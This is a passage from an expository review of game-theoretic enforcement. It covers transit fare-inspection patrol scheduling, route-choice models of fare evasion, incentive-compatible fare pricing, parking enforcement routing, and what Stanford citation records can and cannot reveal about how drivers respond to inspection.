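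The first two constraints contain the rider's best response, which is to pay the fare or risk the fine, whichever costs less.

This program is easy to solve because Yin and colleagues count both fares and fines as the enforcer's income, since both go to the government. In the car park with a 9-dollar permit and a 45-dollar fine, the combined income per driver rises steadily with the inspection probability, reaches 9 dollars at the threshold of 0.2, and then stays there. It doesn't jump at the threshold, as permit sales do, or drop to zero, as fines do. Income is also the same whichever option indifferent drivers choose.

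The drawback is that the enforcer has no reason to prefer a rider who buys a ticket to one who evades and pays the same amount in fines. If every rider evaded and paid an average of $1.40 in fines, the plan would still reach 93 percent of the maximum revenue.

### From the flow back to patrols

Officers need an actual patrol to follow each day. Yin and colleagues recover patrols from the flow. They find a path on which every link has some flow, give that path a probability equal to the smallest flow on any of its links, and subtract that amount from each link on the path. They repeat this until no flow is left. Each round empties at least one link, so the procedure ends quickly.

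Suppose that one unit has to patrol three stations, A, B and C. At 6 p.m. it leaves A for B with probability 0.6 or C for B with probability 0.4. At 7 p.m. it leaves B for C with probability 0.7 or for A with probability 0.3. The procedure can split this flow into three patrols:

- A–B–C with probability 0.6;
- C–B–A with probability 0.3;
- C–B–C with probability 0.1.

Drawing one of these each day reproduces the planned probability on every link.

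The same flow also splits into A–B–C with probability 0.3, A–B–A with probability 0.3 and C–B–C with probability 0.4. Riders face the same risk, but officers change trains at B on 70 percent of days instead of 10 percent. On a real line, patrols can involve so many changes that officers are likely to miss one.

A more serious problem is that some patrols may be too long. The linear program limits total patrol hours, which restricts only the average patrol length. Yin and colleagues give an example with a one-hour limit in which officers can produce the flow only by patrolling for two hours on half of the days and not at all on the others.

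They solve both problems by copying parts of the graph. For the time limit, they make one copy for each possible starting time and keep only the points that officers can reach before their shift ends. With a four-hour limit, the copy for patrols starting at 6 a.m. stops at 10 a.m. No links run between copies, so no patrol can exceed the limit. If patrols last up to seven hours and start on the hour, the new graph is at most seven times as large as the original.

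To limit how often officers switch actions, the graph also has a separate copy of each point for each action they might have just taken, such as riding a particular train or checking passengers at the station. The copies identify which links involve a switch, so the linear program can subtract a small penalty for each one.

Officers can check a rider at most once per trip, but the program may still count more checks than that. If a patrol covers three stretches of a trip and checks half of the passengers on each, the program counts 1.5 checks per rider. The revenue it calculates is therefore an upper limit on what the patrols would bring in. *Fare inspection patrols scheduling in transit systems using a Stackelberg game approach* (Brotcorne, Escalona and colleagues, 2021) uses the exact probabilities instead and develops heuristics for which the distance from the optimum can be measured.

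### Simulated patrols in Los Angeles

Yin and colleagues tested their method on four lines with a fare of $1.50, a fine of $100 and one patrol unit.

| Line | Daily riders | Revenue per rider, 4-hour patrols | Share of maximum revenue | Riders who prefer evasion, 7-hour patrols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 150,000 | $1.22 | 81.3% | 6.8% |
| Blue | 76,900 | $1.31 | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| Green | 38,400 | $1.48 | 98.8% | 0.01% |
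| Gold | 30,900 | $1.45 | 97.0% | 0.01% |

The method has no guarantee in advance, but comparing each plan with the upper limit shows how good it is. The four-hour plans brought in at least 96.5 percent of that limit on every line.

As patrols on the Red Line lengthened from four to seven hours, the share of riders who preferred evasion fell from 38 to 7 percent, and the share who clearly preferred to pay rose from 17 to 43 percent. The remaining riders, nearly half, had an expected fine within 20 cents of the fare, so small errors in their beliefs about the patrols would determine whether they paid.

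These results depend heavily on the assumption that officers check 10 passengers a minute. At that rate, a four-hour patrol checks 2,400 people, or 1.6 percent of the Red Line's riders, just above the 1.5 percent needed to make the fare worth paying. Later studies by members of the same group assume three a minute. The same patrol would then check about 0.5 percent of riders and could bring in at most about 48 cents per rider.

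Patrols can be made simpler with little loss of revenue. The plans with the highest revenue required an average of between 19 and 27 switches in four hours. Giving up 3 percent of revenue reduced the average to fewer than 10 on every line.

### Interrupted patrols

In early trials by the sheriff's department, interruptions cut short four out of five patrols. Officers had to write a ticket, arrest someone or deal with an emergency, and then missed their next train. The schedule didn't tell them what to do after that, so they often abandoned it.

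In *Game-theoretic Randomization for Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Jiang, Yin and colleagues add delays to the graph using a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions whose results are partly random. Suppose officers plan to ride to the next station with probability 0.5 and are delayed one time in ten. A flow of 0.45 then arrives on time, and 0.05 goes to a point representing a later time. The linear program sets the flow out of both points, so officers still have instructions after a delay.

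The instructions give officers a probability for each possible move. If the plan has officers reach a point with probability 0.05, and both reach it and board a train there with probability 0.03, officers who get there should board with probability 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. Jiang and colleagues prove that following this rule everywhere reproduces the planned flow. Headquarters can make all the random draws beforehand, give officers an ordinary schedule and send a new one only after an interruption. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) put this into a smartphone app that selects a new schedule when officers enter their location.

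Riders still choose only whether to buy a ticket. Jiang and colleagues prove that their linear program finds the best commitment in games where the two sides' interests are directly opposed and the effects of separate checks add up. The effects of fare checks don't quite add up, because a rider pays at most one fine per trip, so the program again gives only an upper limit on what a commitment can achieve. In the simulations, the plans always reached more than 99 percent of that limit.

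The Red Line simulations used six units, each patrolling for three hours, and 10-minute delays. Jiang and colleagues compared their plan with TRUSTS schedules whose officers either gave up after a delay or continued with random steps.

| After a delay, officers | Revenue lost as the chance of delay rises from 0 to 25% | Riders who prefer evasion at a 5% chance of delay |
|---|---|---|
| follow new instructions | 3.6% | about 11% |
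| take random steps | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| give up and return to base | 75.4% | 74.3% |

Even a small chance of delay at each step can disrupt most patrols. A patrol with 20 steps and a 5 percent chance of delay at each has only a 36 percent chance of going entirely to plan.

Adding units also reduces the revenue lost to delays. As the chance of delay rose from 0 to 25 percent, the new method's revenue fell by 13.2 percent with three units but only 0.4 percent with nine. Units that could cover for one another might do better still, but the problem grows exponentially with the number of units that coordinate.

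Jiang and colleagues assume that every check has the same chance of delay. But writing tickets causes delays, so officers would fall behind most often where many riders evade the fare.

### Riders who change route

Fixed trips are a reasonable assumption on a single line, but in a larger network riders can go around the inspectors. In *Fare Evasion in Transit Networks*, evaders choose the route with the lowest cost, which is the value of the travel time plus the fine multiplied by the chance of being checked along the way. This model is more realistic about riders but leaves out patrol routes. Instead, the operator sets an inspection probability for each link, and the probabilities can add up to no more than its budget.

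Passengers may choose a route before they leave or adapt along the way. Suppose the fine is 20 euros and includes a ticket for the rest of the trip, and inspectors check the first train with probability 0.5. At the interchange, passengers can take a fast train, which inspectors always check, or a slow one, which they never check but which costs 10 euros' worth of extra time. Choosing either in advance costs an evader 20 euros on average. An evader who adapts takes the fast train if caught on the first train and the slow one otherwise, which lowers the average cost to 15 euros. The paper proves that adapting never reduces the average cost by more than a quarter, the reduction in this example.

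A computer can find the best adaptive route quickly by working backwards from the destination. The operator's problem is strongly NP-hard, whether or not passengers adapt and whether or not the operator can set fares. This holds even with two groups of passengers who don't mind how long they travel. These passengers take any unchecked route, so the operator has to find a small set of links that blocks every route, which is a well-known hard problem.

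The paper's approximation method adds up the inspection probabilities along a route, as TRUSTS does. This overstates the chance of being inspected at least once if inspections are independent. For ten links with a probability of 0.1 each, the sum is 1 and the true chance is 0.65. The sum, capped at 1, is never more than about 1.58 times the true chance.

If the operator can set fares, the method guarantees at least 63 percent of the best possible revenue when passengers choose their route in advance, and at least 47 percent when they adapt. If fares are fixed, it doesn't guarantee any constant share of the best possible revenue. To see why fixed fares are harder, suppose the fare is 4 euros and passengers can avoid all checks by making a detour that costs them 3.90 euros in time. They take the detour, and the operator gets nothing. An operator that could lower the fare to 3.90 euros would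 sell everyone a ticket.

In tests, the plans performed much better than guaranteed. The researchers improved each plan by moving small amounts of inspection from one link to another, working out how passengers would respond, and keeping any change that raised revenue. Across 5,600 test cases, including the Dutch railways and the Amsterdam metro, the plans averaged about 95 percent of the upper limit with fixed fares and more than 97 percent with flexible ones. On the Amsterdam metro, they raised about 7 percent more revenue than plans from an earlier model that added up probabilities. The railway and metro networks and their travel times were real, but the researchers generated the trips at random because privacy rules prevented access to passenger data. For 3,200 of the test cases, they also generated the networks at random.

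### Tickets that don't cover the whole trip

In Berlin in March 2026, an ordinary ticket cost 4 euros and a short-trip ticket, valid for three underground stops, cost 2.80. Someone travelling four stops could buy the cheaper ticket and risk a fine between the third and fourth stops. Buying the ordinary ticket saves money only if the expected fine on that stretch is more than 1.20 euros.

In *Incentive-Compatible Pricing of Public Transportation*, Bó and Ko (2026) let riders choose their route and buy any combination of tickets, or none. For given inspections, the highest fare that riders will pay in full equals the expected fine for making the trip without a ticket. If every fare follows this rule, each stretch costs the same whether riders buy a ticket for it or risk the fine, so a partial ticket saves nothing. They prove that such fares exist for any connected network with some inspection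 on every link.

Inspectors can check only so many people, so riders on a crowded link are less likely to be checked, and fares there must be lower. If the number of checks rises in proportion to the number of inspectors, the lower fares on a busy link exactly offset the larger number of riders. Moving inspectors between links then leaves total revenue unchanged as long as fares change with the inspections, but the allocation still matters if fares are fixed.

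Bó and Ko apply this to the Washington Metro by simulating what would happen if random inspections replaced its gates. On the trip from Huntington to L'Enfant Plaza in the morning peak, the fare is 3.80 dollars and the expected fine for having no ticket is 4.67 dollars. A rider would do best to buy a 3.25-dollar ticket to Pentagon and travel the last, crowded stretch without one, where the expected fine is 22 cents, for an expected saving of 33 cents over the full fare.

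With current fares and inspectors spread evenly, riders on 68 percent of trips would buy no ticket, and fare revenue would fall by 62 percent. With inspections in proportion to passenger numbers, the loss would be 51 percent. Lowering only the fares that encourage underpayment would reduce these losses to 21 and 15 percent, because more riders would buy tickets.

The operator cannot cap each fare separately, because riders can combine tickets. If the trip from X to Y costs 50 cents and the trip from Y to Z costs 70 cents, nobody will pay $1.40 for a ticket from X to Z. Bó and Ko keep lowering such fares until no combination of tickets is cheaper.

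The losses could be larger in reality, because Washington's maximum civil fine for fare evasion was 50 dollars under the law Bó and Ko cite. They chose fines between 61 and 222 dollars, depending on the time of day, so that fares following their rule would raise as much as the current system. The losses could also be smaller, because Bó and Ko assume that every rider knows the risk on every link and will underpay to save a few cents.

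### Parking patrols

Drivers at a meter often don't know how long they will stay. Lei, Zhang and Ouyang (2017), in *Planning of parking enforcement patrol considering drivers’ parking payment behavior*, let them choose how much time to pay for. Suppose parking costs 3 dollars an hour, the fine is 45 dollars, and an officer comes once every three hours on average. An extra hour on the meter costs 3 dollars. Without it, a driver who is still parked can expect to pay 15 dollars in fines. Drivers therefore buy more time until the chance that they will still be there falls to 3/15, or 0.2. In general,

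chance of overstaying = hourly price / (fine × visits per hour).

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, drivers pay nothing. Otherwise, doubling the number of visits halves the chance of overstaying. Because drivers are uncertain about their own plans, they respond gradually instead of switching suddenly as they would at a car park with daily permits.

The formula applies if officers issue another ticket each time they find the same car. If they issue only one, long overstays carry less risk and drivers pay for less time. In the simulation with the most variable parking times, the one-ticket rule raised the expected cost of violations by a third.

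An officer in this model leaves the base, drives from one car park to the next, spends a minute on each ticket and must return within the hour. Frequent visits reduce violations, which gives the officer time to visit more places. The planner must choose routes that finish on time with a probability of, say, 80 percent.

Lei and colleagues estimate the number of tickets by assuming that the share of parked cars in violation when the officer arrives equals the share of drivers who overstay. The estimate can be far too high. In one of their tests, drivers stay for two hours on average, with a standard deviation of half an hour, and 6.7 percent of them overstay where officers come every hour. These drivers overstay by only about 13 minutes on average, so the officer would find less than 1 percent of parked cars in violation.

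The routing problem is NP-hard and also difficult in practice. After eight hours of computing for 25 car parks, the best plan found still had a cost more than twice the proven lower bound. Lei and colleagues therefore also treat the car parks as a continuous density spread over the map, which gives an answer in about a minute. For 10 to 25 car parks, its cost was within 9 percent of that of the best plan found for each problem. Nobody knows how far those plans were from the optimum, so this doesn't guarantee that the faster answer is close to optimal.

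Yahyaei (2025), in *Optimization Models for Parking Enforcement Planning*, gives drivers a simpler choice between parking legally and parking illegally, but doesn't assume that they all pick the cheaper option. The share who park illegally is

e^(θ × V) / (e^(θ × V) + e^(θ × L)),

where V and L are the net benefits of illegal and legal parking, and θ measures how closely drivers follow them. If legal parking is better by 1 dollar and θ is 1, about 27 percent of drivers still park illegally. With a very large θ, nearly all of them choose the better option, as in the threshold model. A θ of zero means that they choose at random.

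Each illegal parker's risk also depends on how many others there are, as in the search model of Nourinejad and Roorda. Yahyaei first calculates each car park's income from parking fees and fines for every possible number of visits. A routing program then uses these figures to choose the visits and routes together. Extra visits can reduce total income when there are few arrivals, because fines fall by more than parking fees rise.

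Yahyaei solves large cases with a heuristic called Kernel Search, which repeatedly solves smaller versions of the problem built from the most promising choices. In his tests, it outperformed a leading commercial solver on larger problems, but it has no proven guarantee. He applied it to 32 car parks and five officers in Montreal. In a second model, officers can return to a car park during the same shift, but only after a minimum interval, because they would find few new violations if they returned sooner.

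## How much are past compliance records worth?

An enforcer needs to know how users at each location respond to inspection before it can rank the locations. It can calculate this from prices and fines alone, or infer it from how many people broke the rule in the past. The value of past records is the extra compliance achieved by a plan that uses them over one that uses only prices and fines, when both plans face the same user behaviour. Jalota and colleagues studied this value with parking records from Stanford.

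### Nine car parks

The study's records cover nine car parks from September 2022 to March 2023. They show when officers visited each car park, how many tickets the officers wrote there each month, and how many spaces it had for each type of permit. The officers belonged to the campus Department of Public Safety, which Stanford Transportation's *Now Live! New Parking Permit Management System* describes as a division of the county sheriff's department. The 45-dollar fines went to the sheriff's department, so the aim in the study is to sell permits rather than to collect fines.

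Jalota and colleagues had no data on individual cars. They assumed that a car fills every space every day and that officers visit a car park at most once a day. For each car park, they used the share of days with a visit as the existing inspection probability. They added these probabilities across the nine car parks to get the inspection budget, so a new schedule could move inspections between car parks but not add any.

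### Thresholds from prices

The first of the two driver models, the price model, does not use the tickets. Some drivers always buy a permit. The others are strategic and buy one only if the inspection probability is at least the permit price divided by the fine.

| Permit | Price per day | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| C | $1.23 | 0.027 |
| Resident/C | $1.38 | 0.031 |
| Resident | $1.50 | 0.033 |
| A | $6.65 | 0.148 |
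| Other | $22.40 | 0.498 |
| Visitor | $35.68 | 0.793 |

With these thresholds, the greedy method ranks car parks that each have one type of permit only by their number of strategic drivers, whatever the permit's price. If 100 strategic drivers need a 9-dollar permit, the enforcer gains 900 dollars for 0.2 units of inspection, or 4,500 dollars per unit. If the permit costs 18 dollars, the enforcer gains 1,800 dollars for 0.4 units, which is the same return.

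Jalota and colleagues ran the greedy method for mixed user types on the nine car parks. The table shows permit income as a percentage of the income under full compliance. The figures for no inspection follow directly from the model.

| Drivers who are strategic | No inspection | Existing schedule | Greedy schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.0 | 85.5 | 90.2 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 63.8 | 75.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 27.6 | 51.2 |

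If all drivers are strategic, the greedy schedule nearly doubles permit income. The existing schedule does little better than inspecting every car park with the same probability.

The three rows contain only one independent result. The model gives every car park the same share of strategic drivers, so changing that share changes how much income is at stake but not the best schedule. An enforcer cannot work out the share from prices alone.

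Even calculating the thresholds requires knowing how often each driver parks, as well as the prices. Stanford Transportation's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gives the price of an A permit from September 2025 as 22 dollars a day or 155 dollars a month, and its *Parking Enforcement* page gives the current fine for a permit violation as 41 dollars. Someone who parks 21 days a month would buy the monthly permit and has a threshold of 155 / (21 × 41), or 0.18. For someone who parks in the same spaces eight days a month, the same monthly permit is still the cheapest option, but the threshold is 0.47.

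### A curve from citations

The second model, the citation model, replaces the single threshold with a curve. At an inspection probability of σ, the share of drivers who skip the permit is

e^(−γσ),

where γ (gamma) measures how strongly drivers respond to inspection. Jalota and colleagues chose this shape because they expect most drivers to be cautious and only a few to enjoy taking risks. Most thresholds are then low, with a long tail of higher ones.

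The curve has one unknown, so one observation is enough to fit it. If c is the share of drivers who skip at the existing inspection probability, then c = e^(−γσ), and therefore

γ = −ln(c) / σ.

Suppose officers inspect a car park with probability 0.2 and find that 1.8 percent of drivers have no permit. The natural logarithm of 0.018 is about −4, so γ is 4/0.2 = 20. If 36.8 percent have no permit, the logarithm is −1 and γ is 5.

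The greedy method needs a finite list of user types, so Jalota and colleagues cut each curve into steps of 0.01. This gives 100 types with thresholds of 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995, plus one type that never buys a permit.

They also multiplied the recorded citations by various factors and refitted the curves to see what would happen if violations were more common. The table again shows percentages of the income from full compliance.

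| Citations | Existing schedule | Greedy schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 96.9 | 98.7 | 1.8 |
| Doubled | 90.3 | 95.6 | 5.3 |
| Multiplied by five | 83.6 | 92.3 | 8.7 |

With the recorded citations, the gain is just over $300,000 a year, or about 2 percent of what the university earns under the existing schedule.

In the middle row, the published figure of 9.7 percent for income lost under the existing schedule looks odd. Each curve passes through its observed point, so doubling the citations should double the loss, from 3.1 to 6.2 percent. Cutting the curves into steps may explain part of the difference, because the rounding matters most where inspections are rare.

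### What the records add

Two car parks, North and South, have 100 drivers each, and officers inspect both with probability 0.2. The records show that 1.8 percent of drivers skip the permit at North and 36.8 percent at South, so γ is 20 at North and 5 at South.

At the current rates, one more percentage point of inspection would sell about 1.8 more permits at South, while one less at North would lose about 0.4. The enforcer should therefore move inspections from North to South until the two effects are equal:

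20 × e^(−20x) = 5 × e^(−5(0.4 − x)),

where x is the inspection probability at North. The solution is x = 0.135, which leaves 0.265 for South.

| Schedule | North | South | Permits sold at North | Permits sold at South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal inspection | 0.2 | 0.2 | 98.2 | 63.2 | 161.4 |
| Using the records | 0.135 | 0.265 | 93.3 | 73.4 | 166.7 |

The value of the records depends on what the enforcer would have done without them. If permits cost 9 dollars, the price model puts both thresholds at 0.2 and leads to equal inspection. The records are then worth 5.3 permits a day, or about 48 dollars.

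If permits cost 18 dollars, both thresholds are 0.4, and the best plan under the price model is to spend the whole budget at one car park. The model gives no basis for choosing between them, because the two look identical without the tickets. According to the fitted curves, this plan sells 100 permits if the enforcer picks North and 86.5 if it picks South. Both totals are far below the 161.4 from equal inspection, so an enforcer with a bad model of its users can do worse than one that keeps inspecting both car parks equally.

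Jalota and colleagues made the same comparison for Stanford. They took the schedule that the price model produces if all drivers are strategic, and calculated what it would earn if drivers followed the curves fitted to citations. This price-based schedule earned less than the existing one when there were few violations and more when there were many. The schedule based on the citations earned more than both at every level of violations.

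The reversal probably occurs because the price-based schedule takes inspections away from some car parks to reach the thresholds at others. Removing all inspections would lose 98 permits at North, but only 18 at a car park where 82 percent of drivers already skip the permit.

The price-based schedule's results appear only in a chart, but its rank limits how much the records can be worth. When violations are few, as at the recorded level, it does worse than the existing schedule, so the records are worth more than the 300,000 dollars a year that the citation-based schedule gains over the existing one. When violations are common enough for the price-based schedule to do better than the existing one, the records are worth less than the citation-based schedule's gain over the existing schedule.

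### One point fits many curves

These figures assume that the fitted curves are correct. The citation-based schedule was designed using the same curves that were then used to evaluate it, so it was almost certain to do better than the existing one. The income under the existing schedule comes fairly directly from observed tickets, but the income under the new schedule is a forecast, since nobody tried it in the field.

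Many other curves pass through the same points. The next table compares the two schedules for North and South under three assumptions about drivers, all of which match the records exactly.

| How drivers respond | Permits sold, equal inspection | Permits sold, using the records |
|---|---|---|
| All follow the exponential curves | 161.4 | 166.7 |
| Half at each car park always buy, and the rest follow an exponential curve | 161.4 | 161.4 |
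| The payers at North buy only if inspection is at least 0.15, and nobody at South responds to inspection | 161.4 | 63.2 |

Unlike the third case, the second is not extreme. The entire gain disappears if half of the drivers would buy a permit anyway.

In the citation model, nobody buys a permit at a car park that officers never visit, because e^(−γσ) is 1 when the inspection probability is zero. No observation in the study supports this assumption, and it counts heavily against any schedule that leaves a car park without inspections.

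The Stanford figures suggest that many drivers would pay anyway. If all drivers were strategic, as the price model defines the term, the existing schedule would bring in 27.6 percent of full permit income, but the tickets imply that it brings in 96.9 percent. The price model can match this figure only if about 4 percent of drivers are strategic and the rest always pay.

Under that assumption, the price-based schedule would raise income by about 1 percent of the full amount, or roughly 170,000 dollars a year. Under the citation model, the same schedule would bring in less than the existing one, even though both models give the same estimate of what the university earns now.

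Drivers may also pay because they risk more than a ticket. Stanford Transportation can revoke the parking privileges of people who violate its permit terms, and in the worst cases employees can lose their jobs and students can lose their places at the university. A driver who fears these penalties may buy a permit even when the expected fine is far below the permit's price.

The formula for γ also tends to favour the existing schedule. Suppose two car parks each have 100 drivers, 5 percent of whom skip the permit, and officers inspect one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. The formula gives a γ of 30 for the first and 6 for the second. Under the formula, the two car parks have equal results because drivers at the rarely inspected one are five times as responsive to inspections.

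Inspecting both car parks with probability 0.3 would then reduce sales from 190 permits to about 183. But if the 5 percent are forgetful people who ignore inspections, and everyone else pays out of habit, sales would stay at 190 under equal inspection. This may partly explain why the existing schedule did much better than equal inspection in the citation model but hardly better in the price model.

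### What a ticket count leaves out

The monthly totals don't show which permits the ticketed drivers should have bought, so Jalota and colleagues divided the tickets among permit types in proportion to the number of spaces. Every permit type in a car park therefore gets the same violation rate and the same γ. In effect, they assume that a driver who saves $1.23 by skipping a permit responds to inspection the same way as one who saves $35.68.

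Dividing tickets equally between types of space can greatly distort the estimate of income at stake. Suppose a car park has 100 C spaces and 100 visitor spaces, and officers find ten cars without permits. An equal split gives a loss of $184.55 a day, but the daily loss would be $12.30 if all ten cars were in C spaces and $356.80 if all were in visitor spaces.

The estimate of γ also depends on how one turns tickets into a violation rate. If 20 of 100 cars have no permit every day and officers come one day in five, they write 20 tickets per visit, or an average of four per day over the whole period. The actual violation rate is 20 percent, which gives a γ of about 8. Dividing by all days instead of inspected days would give 4 percent and a γ of about 16. Jalota and colleagues define c as the share of spaces with a ticket and don't specify which days they count.

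Officers miss some cars, as in the search model of Nourinejad and Roorda, so some violations never become tickets. Empty spaces also make ticket counts understate the violation rate. If half the spaces are empty, the same number of tickets means the violation rate among parked cars is twice as high as it would be if every space were full. Ticket counts may also overstate permit violations, because some tickets may have been for offences unrelated to permits, such as blocking a fire lane.

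Finally, a driver who stops parking illegally may not buy a permit. Stanford charges for parking partly to discourage people from driving alone, and it offers free train passes and shuttles. If a quarter of the deterred drivers took the train or shuttle instead, the university would earn a quarter less from the new schedule than the model predicts, assuming those drivers would otherwise have bought permits of average price.

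### Which data would identify the curve

More tickets collected under the same schedule would measure one point on the curve more precisely but would not show the rest of it. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, analysed this problem for attackers who don't always choose the best target. They wanted to explain why models that predicted attacks well sometimes produced poor schedules for the defender. They concluded that the data must show how attackers respond to a variety of schedules, and that a large number of attacks under a few schedules is not enough.

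A survey by De Nittis and Trovò describes a method that learns attackers' preferences from their responses to just three schedules. Three inspection rates would also be a reasonable minimum for a car park, because a more realistic curve has three unknowns: the share of drivers who always pay, the share who never do, and how strongly the rest respond. Three well-chosen rates could determine these, and a fourth would test whether the curve has the right shape.

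Data from even one more inspection rate can be informative. Suppose the enforcer doubles the inspection probability at South to 0.4 and waits for drivers to notice. If all of them follow the exponential curve, the share who skip payment should fall from 37 to about 14 percent. If half of them always pay, it should fall only to about 27 percent. In the first case the enforcer should move inspections to South, as the records suggested. In the second it would gain nothing by doing so.

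The enforcer should choose at random which car parks get more inspections and which get fewer. In the Stanford records, officers' visits and ticket totals can already vary from month to month. But Stanford Transportation invites people to request enforcement when they suspect violations, so officers may come more often because more drivers are skipping permits. This can make inspections look useless or even harmful, and it is one of several ways past records mislead.

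A trial would need many car parks. In one car park with 100 regular drivers and a violation rate of 5 percent, chance alone could easily move the result by 4 percentage points in either direction if each driver behaves the same way every day. More visits to the same drivers wouldn't help much. With 20 such car parks at each inspection rate, the margin would shrink to about 1 point.

Stanford already collects much better data than the monthly totals. According to Stanford Transportation's *Privacy Policy*, its number-plate cameras record the time and place of each reading and any parking permission linked to the car. The university may use these records to study compliance and the efficiency of enforcement. They would show how many cars were present and how many had no valid permit for each type of space. Some cameras are fixed at places such as car park entrances, so they could also count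 violations on days when no officer comes.

The university keeps these readings for no more than six months unless an investigation or the law requires longer. A study as long as the one by Jalota and colleagues would have to save daily totals along the way. The readings would settle how to divide the tickets among permit types and how to calculate the violation rate, but only a change in the inspection rates can show how drivers respond to inspection.

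Sinha and colleagues compared two models of the curve's shape, a standard one built from exponentials and a flexible one that assumes only that behaviour doesn't change too abruptly. The flexible model better predicted poaching in a Ugandan national park, but such models need more data.

An enforcer doesn't need a curve that is equally accurate everywhere. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one guard protects three targets that are equally important to the defender. The attacker values them at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A defender who believes the values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 still chooses the best schedule, which covers each of the first two targets half the time. Much smaller errors in another direction lead to a worse schedule.

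They therefore trained a model to produce good schedules instead of accurate predictions. In experiments with data from human players, models trained for accuracy had 2 to 20 percent lower prediction error but gave the defender worse results. A car park's enforcer mainly needs to know how many drivers would change their behaviour within the inspection rates it might use. The Stanford records contain one rate for each car park, so the enforcer cannot learn this from them.

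## When do past records mislead, and can the enforcer learn as it goes?

Compliance records have other faults besides covering too few inspection rates, and some get worse the more closely an enforcer follows the records. The enforcer can limit the damage by choosing some inspections for the information they will provide.

### How records mislead

Officers record violations only where they go. Suppose two car parks, East and West, each have 10 unpaid cars every day, whatever the officers do. In one month, an officer visits East four times and West once, and writes 40 tickets at East and 10 at West. If the enforcer divides next month's five visits in proportion to tickets, East gets four again, and the enforcer will never learn from the totals that the two car parks are alike. If it makes all five visits to the car park with more tickets, it gets no new records from West. This would happen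 even if West had 30 unpaid cars a day.

Dividing tickets by visits gives the right answer only while the officer keeps going to West. *Predictive Enforcement* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) cites a simulation by Lum and Isaac that ran the crime-prediction program PredPol on past drug arrests in Oakland. The program concentrated patrols in two areas with a history of crime, although survey-based estimates indicated that drug activity was spread over many more.

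Records made under one inspection schedule may also not predict behaviour under another. If only 2 percent of drivers skip the permit at a car park that officers visit daily, the visits may be the reason the rest pay, so an enforcer who stops visiting because the figure is low may see it rise. People also react to their own experience. De Nittis and Trovò describe attackers who tend to return to the kind of target where they succeeded and avoid the kind where they failed. Researchers had to use figures from the most similar kinds of target to predict attacks on kinds that attackers had not yet faced.

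People who know that the enforcer uses today's records to plan tomorrow's inspections may act to mislead it. For example, drivers could all buy permits for a month so that the enforcer sends the officer elsewhere.

### Rewarding a clean record

Some regulators use records mainly to decide whom to treat harshly. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, a 1988 paper by Winston Harrington, shows how this can raise compliance when fines are limited. The puzzle behind it, described in *Regulatory dealing*, is that firms complied much of the time even though the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violators it found and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying.

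In Harrington's scheme, the agency divides firms into an ordinary group and a target group:

1. It inspects the ordinary group rarely and charges no fines there.
2. If it finds a violation in the ordinary group, it moves the firm to the target group.
3. It inspects the target group more often and charges violators the highest fine allowed.
4. If it finds a target firm complying, it moves the firm back to the ordinary group with some probability. Violators stay.

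Firms then violate in the ordinary group and comply in the target group. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) proposes a cheaper version in which the agency never inspects the ordinary group but moves firms from it into the target group at random. A target firm returns to the ordinary group as soon as an inspection finds it complying.

Suppose complying costs each of 1,000 firms $9,000 a month, the maximum fine is $45,000, and the agency wants half of the firms to comply at any given time. It could pick 500 firms and inspect each with probability 0.2 every month. The table compares this policy with the two schemes under Friesen's model, assuming that firms value a dollar next month at 99 cents today.

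| Scheme | Inspection probability, ordinary group | Inspection probability, target group | Inspections per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 500 firms every month | 0 | 0.200 | 100 |
| Harrington | 0.017 | 0.122 | 70 |
| Friesen | 0 | 0.105 | 52 |

Under Friesen's scheme, a target firm that violates can expect to pay only about $4,700 a month in fines, roughly half the cost of complying. It complies anyway because an inspection that finds it compliant releases it from the target group. It can then violate, saving $9,000 a month, until the agency draws it again, about ten months later on average.

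The prospect of release from the target group can make firms comply even when fines alone never would. If complying cost $60,000 a month, no firm would comply just to avoid a $45,000 fine. But under Friesen's scheme, inspecting firms in the target group with probability 0.67 would be enough to make them comply.

Neither scheme saves anything if the agency wants every firm to comply all the time, because a firm that always complies has nothing to fear from being put in the target group. Even for a goal of 90 percent compliance, Friesen's scheme works only if complying costs no more than about 12 percent of the fine, while Harrington's can still work at higher costs. Friesen also acknowledges two criticisms of both schemes. Firms with identical costs end up controlling pollution by different amounts, which raises the total cost of a given reduction, and the savings may disappear if the agency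 doesn't know what complying costs each firm.

Another explanation of the puzzle is *regulatory dealing*, in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for more compliance elsewhere. Evidence from the US Clean Water Act also complicates the case for concentrating on firms with bad records. Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators. This was because regulators seldom had to carry out the threat against these firms, not because the firms were more sensitive to punishment.

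### Following predictions

*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026), a revised version of *Predictive Enforcement*, gives a full model of an enforcer that inspects where it expects violations. A location switches at random between a risky state, in which people get opportunities to violate, and a safe state, in which they don't. The enforcer cannot see the state, but catching someone proves that the location is risky. Patrolling without catching anyone lowers the estimated risk. If patrols stop, the estimate drifts back to its long-run average, because the state may have changed.

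Suppose each state lasts a month on average. The risky state brings four violations a month, each doing $1,000 of harm. A full-time patrol costs $1,500 a month and stops them all. The location is risky half the time, so never patrolling costs $2,000 a month on average. An enforcer that ignores its records should therefore always patrol.

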